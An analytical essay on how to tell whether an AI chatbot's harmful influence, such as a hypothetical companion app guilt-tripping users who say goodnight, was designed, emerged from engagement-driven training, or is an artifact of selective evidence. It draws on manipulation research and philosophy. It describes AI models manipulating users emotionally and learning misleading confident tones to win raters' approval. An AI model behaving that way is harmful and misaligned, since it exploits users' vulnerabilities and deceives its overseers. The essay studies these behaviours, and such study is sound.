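# Telling deliberate manipulation from unintended optimization in AI systems

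## Three explanations for a harmful influence

Chatbots, recommendation algorithms and similar software can change what people believe, feel or do, to their harm. Much of the argument about any particular case is over its cause, and there are three possible explanations: a designed influence, which somebody aimed at while building or running the system; an emergent influence, which came out of optimizing some objective without anyone aiming at it; and an artifact of interpretation, an apparent pattern that comes from how observers selected or read the evidence. These explanations call for very different remedies. Firing the person responsible won't correct a badly chosen objective, and changing the objective won't help if the apparent pattern isn't real.

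Wren is a hypothetical companion chatbot. Some users complain that they feel guilty when they say goodnight to it. When one user types that she has to sleep, Wren replies that it had been looking forward to this all day and supposes it will just wait here in the dark. She stays another twenty minutes. Somebody posts two hundred screenshots of similar exchanges under a headline accusing the company of building Wren to make users feel guilty about leaving.

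Real apps behave this way. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a working paper, analyzed 1,200 real farewells across the six most-downloaded companion apps. The apps responded to 43% of them with one of six recurring tactics, including guilt appeals. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives a lower figure, a little over 37%, and reports that engagement after the goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. The tactics are common and can work very well, but these figures don't establish why the apps use them.

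### What would have to be true

If Wren's guilt trips are designed, someone wanted users to feel guilty about leaving, and that wish affected how the product was built. For example, a writer may have added a line to the chatbot's instructions telling it to sound hurt when users say goodbye. Removing that line should then stop most of the guilt trips. The influence is deliberate even if the writer meant no harm and thought a little guilt was charming and good for subscriptions.

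If the guilt trips are emergent, nobody intended them. The company trained Wren to keep conversations going, the model produced all sorts of replies to goodbyes, and training made the reproachful ones more frequent because they happened to keep people typing. This explanation requires that the company used a training score that guilt raises, and that reproachful replies turned up often enough for training to act on them. If it is right, retraining the model with a score that ignores session length should make the reproaches rarer, even with the same instructions.

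And if the pattern is an artifact? Suppose Wren's users say goodbye a million times a day, and one reply in a thousand sounds a bit sour, at goodbyes and everywhere else. That yields a thousand screenshots a day for anyone who wants to collect them, so two hundred prove very little. A better test would draw farewells at random, mix them with replies to ordinary messages, and have raters label them without knowing what the dispute is about. If the raters find no more reproach at goodbyes than elsewhere, the collecting made the pattern. (The woman who lost twenty minutes of sleep still lost them. What disappears is the claim that Wren has a habit.)

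### Effects that people discover and leave alone

Suppose Wren's guilt trips emerge in January without anyone having planned them. In March, an analyst notices them, works out that they account for much of the growth in evening use, and writes to her managers. The managers look at the chart but change nothing, and the guilt trips are still happening in September.

By September, the guilt is knowingly kept, meaning that it emerged unplanned and people left it in place after learning of it. Optimization started the behavior, but it continues because people decided to keep it. The answer to whether the company did it on purpose therefore differs between February and September, and a good deal of disagreement comes from not specifying the date.

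How close this comes to design depends on what the managers knew. They could have known that sessions had grown longer without knowing that guilt was the cause. To count as having kept the influence, they must also have had a way to remove it. Some companies would rather not find out. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a public demonstration of manipulation would hurt the company, which is one reason outside researchers rarely get permission to study deployed systems. A company that never looked has not, strictly, kept anything knowingly, but that is a weak defense.

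### Whose intention

A claim that "they did it on purpose" must specify who "they" are, and with Wren there are at least three candidates, including an individual employee and the company. An employee can try to make users feel guilty by adding a sentence to the instructions without telling anyone. A company has no single mind, so a claim about its intention is a claim about what people with authority proposed, approved or declined to stop. Either can intend the guilt without the other. The employee may be acting alone, or the executives may have ordered it while the engineer who implemented it thought she was fixing a bug.

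Even an admission of intent may not show that a particular effect was intended. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said that its makers knew they were building something to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". The philosopher Michael Klenk discusses the remark in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) and says that any such intention is only tenuously linked to the effect on a particular user. An executive can want people's attention in general without knowing what the software will do at eleven at night to the woman who wants to go to bed.

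The remaining explanation is model-level intent, which means that the system itself selects an action because of the result it predicts. Wren would have this intent if its processing included something like a prediction that guilt would keep the user from leaving, and if that prediction caused the reproach. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intent based on criteria such as foresight and the availability of alternatives. A model could plan the manipulation without the company having planned it, and a company that did plan it could use a model that only continues text in a needy voice.

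### How a model comes to behave as it does

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing. Novels and forums contain many examples of people making one another feel bad about leaving, so a model can learn to use guilt trips. Carroll and colleagues regard such imitation as the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model, and they note that manipulation is hard to filter out because it can be subtle. The manipulation could be deliberate if someone chose the training text to produce it, for example by adding ten thousand transcripts of people pressuring their partners to stay.

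Reinforcement learning comes next. This training makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that received a high score. In one common version, people rate replies, developers fit a reward function to those ratings, and training pushes the chatbot toward replies that the function scores highly. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without further constraints, this likely creates an incentive to win the raters' approval by any available means. They mention the authoritative tone language models use when they get facts wrong, which may persist because it misleads raters.

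Wren's score might be minutes per session. Someone could have chosen that measure because longer sessions bring in more money, or because they expected the model to discover guilt as a way to prolong sessions. Only the second reason involves an intention about guilt, but the training code would look the same in either case.

The company running the product also writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the chatbot gets before the user's message. This is probably the easiest place to insert an intention and to find one later. An operator can also use the prompt to set a goal while leaving the means to the model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies in which 10,101 participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model that was covertly arguing for one side. In one condition,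 the system prompt included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it gave the model the covert goal and left the tactics open, but prohibited invented facts and deception. If Wren's prompt tells it only to keep the user talking, its use of guilt to do so is emergent, even though the operator intended the longer sessions.

Finally, a harmful influence can come from A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares a metric. Software can run the whole procedure and install the winner by itself, as Klenk explains in Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), drawing on Harry Brignull's work on deceptive design. A designer who only wanted a "good" page can end up with one that exploits its visitors. People can also act with intent at several points. They can write a guilt-inducing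 version and include it in the test, choose the metric expecting that version to win, or read the results and approve them. When the process is fully automated, the product changes without anyone reading the results.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort the possible notions of AI manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. These four axes are useful even to someone who doesn't care what "manipulation" means.

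A system has an incentive for a behavior when the behavior raises the score it receives in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the score, and arrows from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to control a variable X if a path runs from its decisions to its score through X. In Wren's case, the user's guilt is on such a path because the reply affects her guilt, the guilt affects whether she stays, and staying adds minutes.

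The incentive to influence users depends a good deal on the time horizon used in training. A recommender that picks a post at each step and collects a reward has little to gain from changing the user if training counts only the next reward. If training maximizes the sum of rewards over many steps, the recommender may gain a lot by making her easier to please later. For Wren, a longer horizon could have the opposite effect. Guilt that adds twenty minutes tonight might lose a subscriber by spring, and in that case a score based on yearly retention would penalize behavior that a nightly score rewards.

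None of this shows that the system acts on the incentive. Training may have had too little data or stopped too early, the model may lack the capacity, or the process may have settled on a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves. Wren could have learned to hold people just as long by telling stories with cliffhangers, and never learned to use guilt. Guilt-tripping doesn't show that there was an incentive, either, because a model that imitates sulky characters from novels can guilt-trip people even when doing so doesn't raise its score. So the fact that a behavior is profitable is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to conclude that the incentive caused the behavior. Better evidence would show that the guilt-tripping increases and decreases as someone changes how the model is scored.

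Under the definition Carroll and colleagues adopt, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. Training often involves trying things more or less at random, and a single reproach produced this way may well raise the score without being part of any strategy. They insist that attributing intent to a system does not reduce its designers' responsibility, and they concede that there is no agreed way to measure intent.

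Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues lean toward requiring it for manipulation, because someone who is aware and agrees is being persuaded, while someone who is aware and doesn't agree is being coerced. Wren doesn't fit either category well. A user who rolls her eyes at the sulking and stays anyway hasn't quite agreed to anything, but she is also free to close the app.

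Harm is hard to establish. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, so the judgment depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without Wren's guilt trips, the user might have slept, or she might have opened a different app and stayed up just as late. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning whether or not it succeeds, from outcome harm, which lies in what the person then believes or does to her own detriment. In their experiments, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds, so counting Wren's guilt trips would be a poor way to estimate outcome harm.

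### Does manipulation have to be intended?

Philosophers were debating this before chatbots made it urgent. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), includes a case much like Wren, in which an algorithm tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases engagement. Some of what it keeps would count as manipulation if a human had chosen it deliberately, which raises the question of whether it still counts when no human did.

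Noggle's own early account, *Manipulative Actions* (1996), defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that the manipulator accepts for them. By this definition, a prompt writer who thinks users owe Wren nothing but tries to make them feel indebted is manipulating them. A writer who sincerely believes that logging off is unkind is not manipulating users by making them feel guilty about it, though it seems strange that sincerity would excuse this. If the guilt emerged from training, nobody manipulated anyone, because nobody attempted to.

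Klenk also objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators seldom aim to cause a faulty state of mind. They want the person to do something, and the faulty state is a side effect. This seems true of the prompt writer, who wants more minutes of use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's more recent theory defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and it counts giving in to pressure against one's better judgment as a mistake. A user who stays up with Wren when she knows she should sleep is a good example.

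Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. They think open guilt-tripping is usually a covert attempt that failed to stay hidden, and that strictly speaking it succeeds as manipulation only if the target doesn't see what is going on. If Wren guilt-trips deliberately, the same reply would therefore manipulate the user who just feels vaguely bad but not her friend who spots the trick. Wren would manipulate neither of them if its guilt-tripping emerged without any intention behind it.

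Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, doubts that whether an influence is manipulative should depend on whether the target notices it. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, even though everyone can see what he is doing. If noticing an influence stopped it from being manipulation, Klenk argues, victims would bear part of the duty to prevent it, and governments would be tempted to educate the public when they should be regulating the perpetrators. Susser and colleagues can reply that a failed attempt at concealment is still an attempt, but the father doesn't seem to be concealing anything.

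Marcia Baron loosens the requirement on intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is enough for manipulators to aim at getting someone to do what they want and to be reckless about how they do it, even if they are unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne's example of Joan goes further. Joan showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts that make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. It still seems natural to call her manipulative.

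This changes the verdict on Wren. A product manager who wants longer sessions, orders the training and never checks how the model achieves them satisfies Baron's condition, even though the model's use of guilt is emergent. A manager who checked with reasonable care but missed the use of guilt does not satisfy the condition.

On Klenk's account, manipulation doesn't require even recklessness about harm. A manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons she has for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, then switched to indifference because many manipulators are extremely careful. *Rethinking Manipulation* also replaces the aim with a function, so manipulation doesn't require human intention. A recommender that keeps whatever holds attention has the function of holding attention,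 and nothing in its output is there to show viewers why they should keep watching. Wren easily meets this definition, since training selected the sulking because it works, regardless of whether the user had a reason to stay.

The drawback of Klenk's account is its breadth. It would also count a Wren that kept people up with good jokes as manipulative, if the jokes were there only because they lengthen sessions. Klenk admits that avoiding an overly broad verdict on generative AI remains a challenge. He tries to reduce the problem by treating manipulation as not wrong in itself, since parents routinely manipulate small children, but on that view calling Wren manipulative is not much of an accusation.

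Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson also don't require intention, but they limit more carefully what counts as manipulation. They summarize their argument in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). In their hypothetical, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to show people what interests them, and it ends up feeding extremist videos to viewers who find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer foresaw none of this. The algorithm gets around the viewers' rational decision-making, but that alone doesn't show that it manipulates them, as a second example illustrates. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and is overcome by the urge to drink. The stranger has also gotten around Daniel's rational decision-making, but without manipulating him.

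They require that the influence help explain why the behavior exists. The stranger's face doesn't meet this requirement, because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. The algorithm does, because it shows the videos partly since they keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to. By this test, Wren manipulates its users if training on session length selected for its guilt-tripping. If the guilt-tripping came only from imitating novels and was never selected for its effect, Wren isn't manipulating them, however bad they feel.

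Two people can therefore agree on every fact about Wren and still disagree about whether it is manipulative. They will also look for different facts. Someone who sides with Noggle's early account or with Susser and colleagues needs evidence of what a person was trying to do, such as prompts, memos or instructions to raters. On Baron's view, the checks the company skipped also matter. For Klenk and for Pepp and colleagues, the history of training and selection can be enough, and no memo would change that conclusion.

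The views differ less after the analyst sends her message in March. By then the managers want the long sessions, know what produces them and carry on, which is at least as bad as recklessness. There is a case against them even on Noggle's early account, because people who let a guilt trip continue for its results are hard to distinguish from people attempting one.

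## What the philosophy of conspiracy theories says about inferring a plan

The claim that Wren's makers secretly planned its guilt trips is a conspiracy theory, at least in the neutral sense most philosophers use, where the term means a theory that explains something by a group's secret plan. The philosopher of science Karl Popper distrusted such explanations. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* he attacked the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social phenomenon means finding the people who wanted and planned it. Popper accepted that people conspire, but he thought they rarely succeed, because so little in social life turns out as anyone intends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he wanted social scientists to explain the consequences that nobody foresaw. For Wren, that would mean looking for unintended effects of things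 the company did for ordinary reasons, such as choosing a training score.

In *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, Charles Pigden (1995) replied that Popper had refuted a view nobody holds. Even politicians who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must believe that plots can fail. Some events have no planner, but that is no reason to think that a particular event has none. Pigden also denied that conspiracies are rare or feeble. Every coup requires a conspiracy, and some coups succeed. In 1688, plots involving noblemen, army officers and the king's daughter helped put William III on the English throne. Plots that eventually fail can also succeed at many of their steps.

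Pigden's main example is the raise George II received when he came to the throne in 1727. He hesitated in public over who would be prime minister, and rival factions bid for his favor by raising his Civil List, the money Parliament granted him. Perhaps someone close to him, probably Queen Caroline, saw that a delay would get him more money and arranged one. Perhaps he really was undecided, and someone noticed the benefit and advised him to keep his decision to himself. Or perhaps he was just indecisive and got lucky. In the terms used for Wren, the raise was designed in the first case, emerged and was knowingly kept going in the second, and simply emerged in the third.

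The courtier Lord Hervey, who left a memoir of these events, couldn't tell which explanation was right. He worried that he might "attribute that to prudence which was only owing to an accident". The raise itself doesn't help decide, since all three explanations lead to it. The Duke of Newcastle's papers are more useful because they show that Robert Walpole, who was supposedly in disgrace, discussed the Civil List with the new king the day after news of the old king's death reached England. Pigden thinks this makes a plot probable. But there is no record of anyone suggesting the delay, and a king who wanted money would have talked about it even without a plot.

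Galbraith (2022), in *Pigden Revisited, or In Defence of Popper's Critique of the Conspiracy Theory*, argues that Pigden misread Popper. In Galbraith's view, Popper was criticizing social scientists who stop once they have found somebody's intention, whether a plotter's or a Great Man's. He wasn't telling anyone to dismiss particular accusations, and Galbraith thinks he would probably have agreed with Pigden that each deserves a critical look. If Galbraith is right, an investigator who found a memo proposing guilt trips but never asked whether it affected Wren would be making the mistake Popper had in mind.

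Pigden (2024), in *How to make conspiracy theory research intellectually respectable*, considers it generally irrational to blame hidden plotters when there is an obvious "invisible hand" explanation, in which many people pursuing their own ends produce a result that none of them intended. (A feedback loop, in which an effect keeps its own cause going, is a similar alternative to a plan.) His example is advertising that makes women feel insecure. If this holds women back, he thinks it does so because individual advertisers want to sell things, without anyone needing a plan to keep women down. The advertisers may well intend the insecurity, however, so an unplanned outcome can still result from effects that individuals planned.

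### Suspicion as a default

Among philosophers, generalists distrust conspiracy theories as a class, while particularists such as Pigden judge each theory on its evidence. Some of the disagreement is verbal, because anyone who defines conspiracy theories as improbable makes generalism true by definition. *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories* describes a weaker thesis that generalists more plausibly hold, which is that believing a conspiracy theory is wrong by default because of features all such theories share. Evidence can override this default, so a generalist of this kind and a particularist can reach the same conclusion from the same documents, although they differ in how much evidence they require.

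Neither position has much bearing on a single employee acting alone. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) points out that one person acting alone is not a conspiracy. If one writer slipped a line about sounding hurt into Wren's instructions, the claim that the guilt trips are deliberate isn't a conspiracy theory, so a distrust of conspiracy theories is not yet a reason to doubt it.

### Facts that the official account doesn't fit

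Accusations of design often start from a detail that the company's account leaves out. Keeley calls such details errant data. The official account doesn't explain some of them, and others would contradict it if true. He finds both kinds in the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Early news reports suggested that a federal agency had received a warning, and the official account never explained those reports. Timothy McVeigh, whom a jury later convicted, drove away in a car without license plates, which is odd behavior for a capable ringleader. A theory in which federal agents used McVeigh as a scapegoat explains both details, so it seems to explain more than the official account.

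Keeley thinks this advantage is mostly an illusion. Some reports about any large event are false, so a theory that fits every report must fit some false ones, and even a true account should leave a few reports unexplained.

Suppose Wren's company says that the guilt trips came from training on session length, which began in January. Wren also sulks more in Portuguese than in English, and nobody at the company knows why, but this doesn't contradict the company's explanation. A screenshot of a guilt trip from the previous November would be worse for the company because, if the date is right, it would contradict that explanation. It still wouldn't show that anyone planned the guilt trips, since Wren could have picked up sulking from novels long before January.

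Steve Clarke objects that whether data count as errant depends on the theory one already accepts. Dentith argues in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that rival theories usually each leave something out, so relying on anomalies is not a fault peculiar to conspiracy theorists. For example, some theories that the US government staged the September 11 attacks do not explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claims responsibility. Dentith takes outright contradictions more seriously. The fact that Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died of VX nerve poison was enough to refute his government's story about a heart attack.

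Keeley and Dentith are each partly right. A loose end is weak evidence, and using it properly means listing the loose ends that each explanation leaves. People who believe Wren's instructions contain a hidden guilt line should have to explain why Wren also sulks, if it does, in a version of the app that runs on different instructions.

### Motive and character

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hepfer holds that a conspiracy theory should give the conspirators a clear goal that they would have benefited from achieving. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't narrow down the suspects much. In his own example, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the possible conspirators with plausible motives include the American mafia, the Russian secret service, Fidel Castro, the military-industrial complex and the US Secret Service.

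The problem is worse with software, because training can produce profitable guilt trips with or without a plan. Guilt trips that lost money would be more informative. They would be evidence against a profit-seeking plan, but they wouldn't rule out every plan, since some people enjoy skulduggery for its own sake. Pigden recalls that G. Gordon Liddy, one of the men behind the Watergate burglary, seriously proposed luring Democratic convention delegates onto yachts to be seduced by call girls. The risks were enormous and the likely gains small.

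Clarke thinks that conspiracy theorists tend to commit the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining behavior too much by people's dispositions and too little by their situation. For example, they explain Elvis Presley's funeral by his and his helpers' wish to deceive the public, rather than by his heart failure. Pigden answers that this isn't an error if people often do act differently because they have different dispositions. David Coady adds that the charge undermines itself, because it explains belief in plots by a disposition, namely the tendency to think about dispositions. Coady's point doesn't settle much, because a bias can be real even if describing it means describing people's dispositions.

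The larger difficulty with applying Clarke's point to Wren is that a situational explanation can include an intention. A writer might have a quarterly target and a manager who asks about session length every morning. If she adds the guilt line under pressure that most people would have given in to, her situation explains why she did it, but she still did it on purpose. The attribution error is a reason to hesitate before calling her callous, but a much weaker reason to doubt that she wrote the line.

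### Predictions and excuses

*The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) observes that conspiracy theories, strangely, predict little evidence in their own favor and sometimes even predict evidence against themselves. For example, if somebody at Wren's company hid a guilt line, they would presumably show reporters instructions without it.

Keeley doesn't fault conspiracy theories simply because the available evidence can't refute them. People investigating Richard Nixon had every reason to expect obstruction, whereas physicists don't have to worry that neutrinos are trying to avoid them. Had Nixon's investigators insisted from the start on a theory that the available evidence could refute, they might have given up on Watergate too early. Keeley objects to what happens later. In the Oklahoma City case, suspicion begins with a few agents of one federal bureau. The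 FBI then investigates and reports no such plot, so believers conclude that the FBI is in on it, along with the journalists who looked into the story and found nothing. Every addition makes the theory harder to believe and leaves the believer with fewer sources to trust about anything else.

Clarke replies that distrust needn't spread like this, because people can doubt particular people on a particular issue. That seems right for small plots, since a person can disbelieve Wren's press office without disbelieving its accountants or the newspapers. But Keeley's worry still applies if that person has to suspect more people of lying each time a check finds nothing.

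Clarke's own test comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. In Lakatos's sense, a research program has a hard core of claims its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions they will change. It is progressive if it leads to successful new predictions, and it degenerates if its supporters only adjust the belt to accommodate contrary evidence. The Watergate theory was progressive because it let journalists correctly predict some of the behavior of the people involved. The theory that Elvis faked his death led to no confirmed predictions, for example about odd behavior by his relatives. Pigden objects that Clarke never showed that conspiracy theories in general degenerate, and that historians accept many of them. This is a good objection to the generalization, but the test can still be applied to individual theories.

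The theory of a hidden guilt line in Wren's instructions predicts that the guilt trips started around the time of an edit and will stop when someone removes the line. Now suppose a copy of the instructions leaks and contains no such line. The accuser says the copy is a fake. Three former employees say they never saw the line, and the accuser says they are afraid of the company's lawyers. Either excuse could be true. But if the accuser can't also name some new place to look, the theory no longer predicts anything that anyone could check.

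The company has to meet the same standard. Suppose it blames the training score and retrains Wren on a different one, but Wren sulks just as much. The company can say that the old habit is hard to remove, and that may be true. It should then be able to say what further training would remove the habit, and be willing to test that.

How much a failed search for evidence should count depends on how good the search was. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keeley later argued that a lack of evidence lowers a theory's credibility when people have searched diligently and similar searches in similar cases have succeeded. An engineer who finds nothing after reading every version of the instructions therefore has stronger evidence against a plan than a reporter who emailed the press office and got no reply.

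### How many people have to keep quiet

A theory becomes less likely with every named conspirator it adds, because the probability that two people both took part is never higher than the probability that one of them did. People also talk, and Keeley finds it implausible that every agent in an office could keep an explosive secret even from lovers and relatives.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this intuition into a formula. Suppose N people share a secret and each has a probability p per year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident. Then the probability that at least one of them does so in a given year is

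φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treats leaks as independent random events that occur at the rate φ. The probability that the secret is out by year t is then

L(t) = 1 − e^(−φt)

This version requires N to stay constant. If conspirators die or leave, φ changes from year to year, so *Correction* (Grimes 2016) replaces φt with the integral of φ from 0 to t.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, a surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin had become available; and a scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for p. He overcounted the conspirators on purpose, because if more people kept a secret for the same time, each must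 have been less likely to leak it. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA staff over six years, which gives a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times as high.

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable, but how quickly depends heavily on the leak rate, p. For a thousand people over ten years, the formula gives a 4% chance of exposure at the PRISM rate and an 89% chance at the FBI rate.

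Dentith's more basic objection is that the three cases don't measure how often conspirators talk, which is what the model needs. Grimes assumes that conspirators gave the secrets away, and his model leaves out discovery by outsiders. But Edward Snowden presents himself as someone who discovered the surveillance, not as a participant. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service and went to the press when his superiors ignored him, and researchers had been publishing on the study in medical journals all along. Frederic Whitehurst found the FBI's problems by checking other people's work. If Dentith is right, the cases provide little evidence of the rate at which conspirators talk, so although the formula still stands, nobody knows what number to put into it.

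All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that people are still keeping makes conspirators look more likely to talk than they are. Grimes also assumes that the process is memoryless, as he puts it in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, so a leak is no more likely after a tense year than after a calm one. That may not hold in a company, where one resignation can prompt several more.

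Even a rough model can separate two versions of the accusation against Wren. If making users feel guilty was a secret program that 300 employees worked on for three years, then at the FBI rate there is a 19% chance that somebody would have revealed it. If one employee edited one instruction, the chance over the same three years is less than one in a thousand. Even if she were a hundred times as likely to reveal it, the chance would be only about 7%. So "someone would have talked" is a fair objection to the claim that there was a large secret program, but a very weak one to the claim that one employee edited a line. *Can You Keep a Secret?* calls this the argument from loose lips and likewise grants that it can't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members.

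An edit can also come to light through an entry in a change log, or when a user gets the chatbot to repeat its instructions. If one person made the edit, an investigator should put more effort into records than into finding a whistleblower. If the guilt instead emerged from training and managers let it continue, the people who had to keep quiet are those who read the analyst's message in March, perhaps a dozen.

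### Hanlon's razor

People often try to settle arguments about motives with Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity". Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) state it more carefully in *Hanlon's Razor*. When a moral defect and an epistemic defect are both plausible explanations of someone's error, one shouldn't blame the moral defect if the epistemic one is enough to explain the error. They use "malice" broadly, to include unwarranted self-interest and lack of empathy as well as cruelty, and "stupidity" to include missing information, a lapse of attention, and circumstances that would mislead even a good reasoner.

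There is a fair amount of evidence that people need such advice. In research on the side-effect effect, people often judge an unintended side effect to be more intentional when it is bad than when it is good. Suppose Wren's manager cares only about session length, and training on it makes users feel guilty. Many people will say the manager did this on purpose, but few would say so if the same training had made users more patient with their children.

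Ballantyne and Ditto also describe experiments by Joel Walmsley and Cathal O'Madagain on what they call the worst-motive fallacy. Participants expected other people to act on their worst motive, and when told that someone had both good and bad motives, they tended to treat the bad one as the main one. Other studies found that people readily attribute self-interest to their opponents, especially when they are strongly involved in the issue, as a user who has lost sleep over Wren would be.

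Hanlon's razor doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. It would do so only if stupidity were the more common cause of error in the cases where people use it, and Ballantyne and Ditto don't think anyone can assume that. Sometimes the person accused of an error is right, or the cause is malice, or malice and stupidity together, as when Nixon sent his "plumbers" to break into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Warning people about a bias also often fails to correct it and can backfire.

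The razor is also easy to exploit. Someone with bad motives can pretend to be inept or uninformed, and a person who insists on ruling out stupidity first will keep giving them the benefit of the doubt. Wren's company could say for years that it had no idea why evening use was rising. In ordinary life, mistakes that always favor the person who makes them may raise suspicion. That clue is much weaker with a trained system, because optimization produces a steady run of profitable accidents without anyone pretending. Dated records of who knew what are better evidence. If the company says an internal review cleared everyone but won't release the review, Dentith's advice about secret evidence applies, which is to stay agnostic about how much it is worth unless some public evidence supports it.

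The razor has another defect when applied to Wren. It separates moral failings from intellectual ones, but not plans from accidents. The writer who thought a little guilt was charming planned the guilt trips without malice. A manager who never checked what training had produced, because she liked the revenue, planned nothing, but her self-interest counts as malice in Ballantyne and Ditto's sense. Someone could apply the razor correctly to both and still not know whether the guilt was designed.

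### A worked comparison

Bayes' rule is one way to combine these considerations. One multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the new evidence if that explanation were true (its likelihood), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Every figure in the following example is invented.

Suppose that before seeing any evidence, an investigator assigns a probability of 0.10 that Wren's guilt trips are designed, 0.60 that they are emergent, and 0.30 that the pattern is an artifact of interpretation. She then learns that the company profits from them. She thinks the probability of this was 0.9 if they are designed or emergent, but only 0.3 if there is no real pattern to profit from. Later she finds an internal document that names making users feel guilty as a goal. She puts the probability of such a document at 0.4 if the guilt trips are designed, since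 people who plan such things don't always write them down, and at 0.01 under either other explanation.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of profit | After learning of the profit | Likelihood of the document | After finding the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Emergent | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Artifact | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

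The profit raises the probability of design slightly, from 0.10 to 0.125, but only because it makes the artifact explanation less probable. Emergence is still six times as probable as design. The document, by contrast, is 40 times as probable under design as under emergence (a likelihood ratio of 40 to 1), so it raises the probability of design to about 0.85.

Her priors could easily be wrong. If she had given design a prior of 0.01 and split the rest between the other two explanations in the same proportion as before, the same evidence would have raised the probability of design to only about 0.34. A prior of 0.40 would have led to about 0.97. Whatever the priors, the profit leaves the ratio of design to emergence unchanged and the document multiplies it by 40, so two people who disagree about the priors can still agree on which evidence matters. They may need a second, independent document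 before they agree on the conclusion.

Priors are hard to choose, and philosophers disagree about how to do it. Dentith thinks people usually set the prior for conspiracies too low because they underestimate how many there have been. Lee Basham thinks the problem is circular, because judging a conspiracy theory requires an assumption about how conspiratorial society is, and one can't know that without judging conspiracy theories. Information about what the suspected group has done before helps when it exists. Pigden describes a civil rights worker's husband who receives an anonymous letter about his wife's supposed affair. The simple explanation is that a malicious acquaintance wrote it, and the idea that the FBI forged it to wreck the marriage sounds absurd unless one knows that the FBI did this in some cases as part of COINTELPRO, its program of harassing people it considered subversive.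 A good prior for Wren would likewise depend on what its makers had done with earlier products.

The likelihoods also matter. If the chance of finding such a document without any design were 0.05 instead of 0.01, because staff joke in memos or write down ideas that nobody carries out, finding one would raise the probability of design to only about 0.53 with the original priors. If a thorough search finds no document, the probability of design falls from 0.125 to about 0.08. Someone who believes in a secret plan can say that she expected the search to find nothing, but she can't count this as support, because finding nothing is even more likely if there was no plan.

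The date on the document may matter most. The figure of 0.01 makes sense for a document written before the guilt trips began. After the analyst's message in March, a manager who never planned the guilt might well start listing it as a goal because it works. If the chance of that is 0.2, then given a document from April, the probability of design is only about 0.25 and the probability of emergence is about 0.74. The April document would still be very good evidence that the company knowingly kept the guilt trips.

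## Explaining a harm by the benefit it brings

In the worked comparison, learning that the company profits from Wren's guilt trips did not change the odds of design versus emergence. But the profit is probably part of the reason the guilt trips are still there in September. A functional explanation explains why something persists by the benefit it brings to someone. Such an explanation can be true even when nobody planned anything, but it is very easy to get wrong because nearly every harm benefits somebody.

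### Functions that nobody intended

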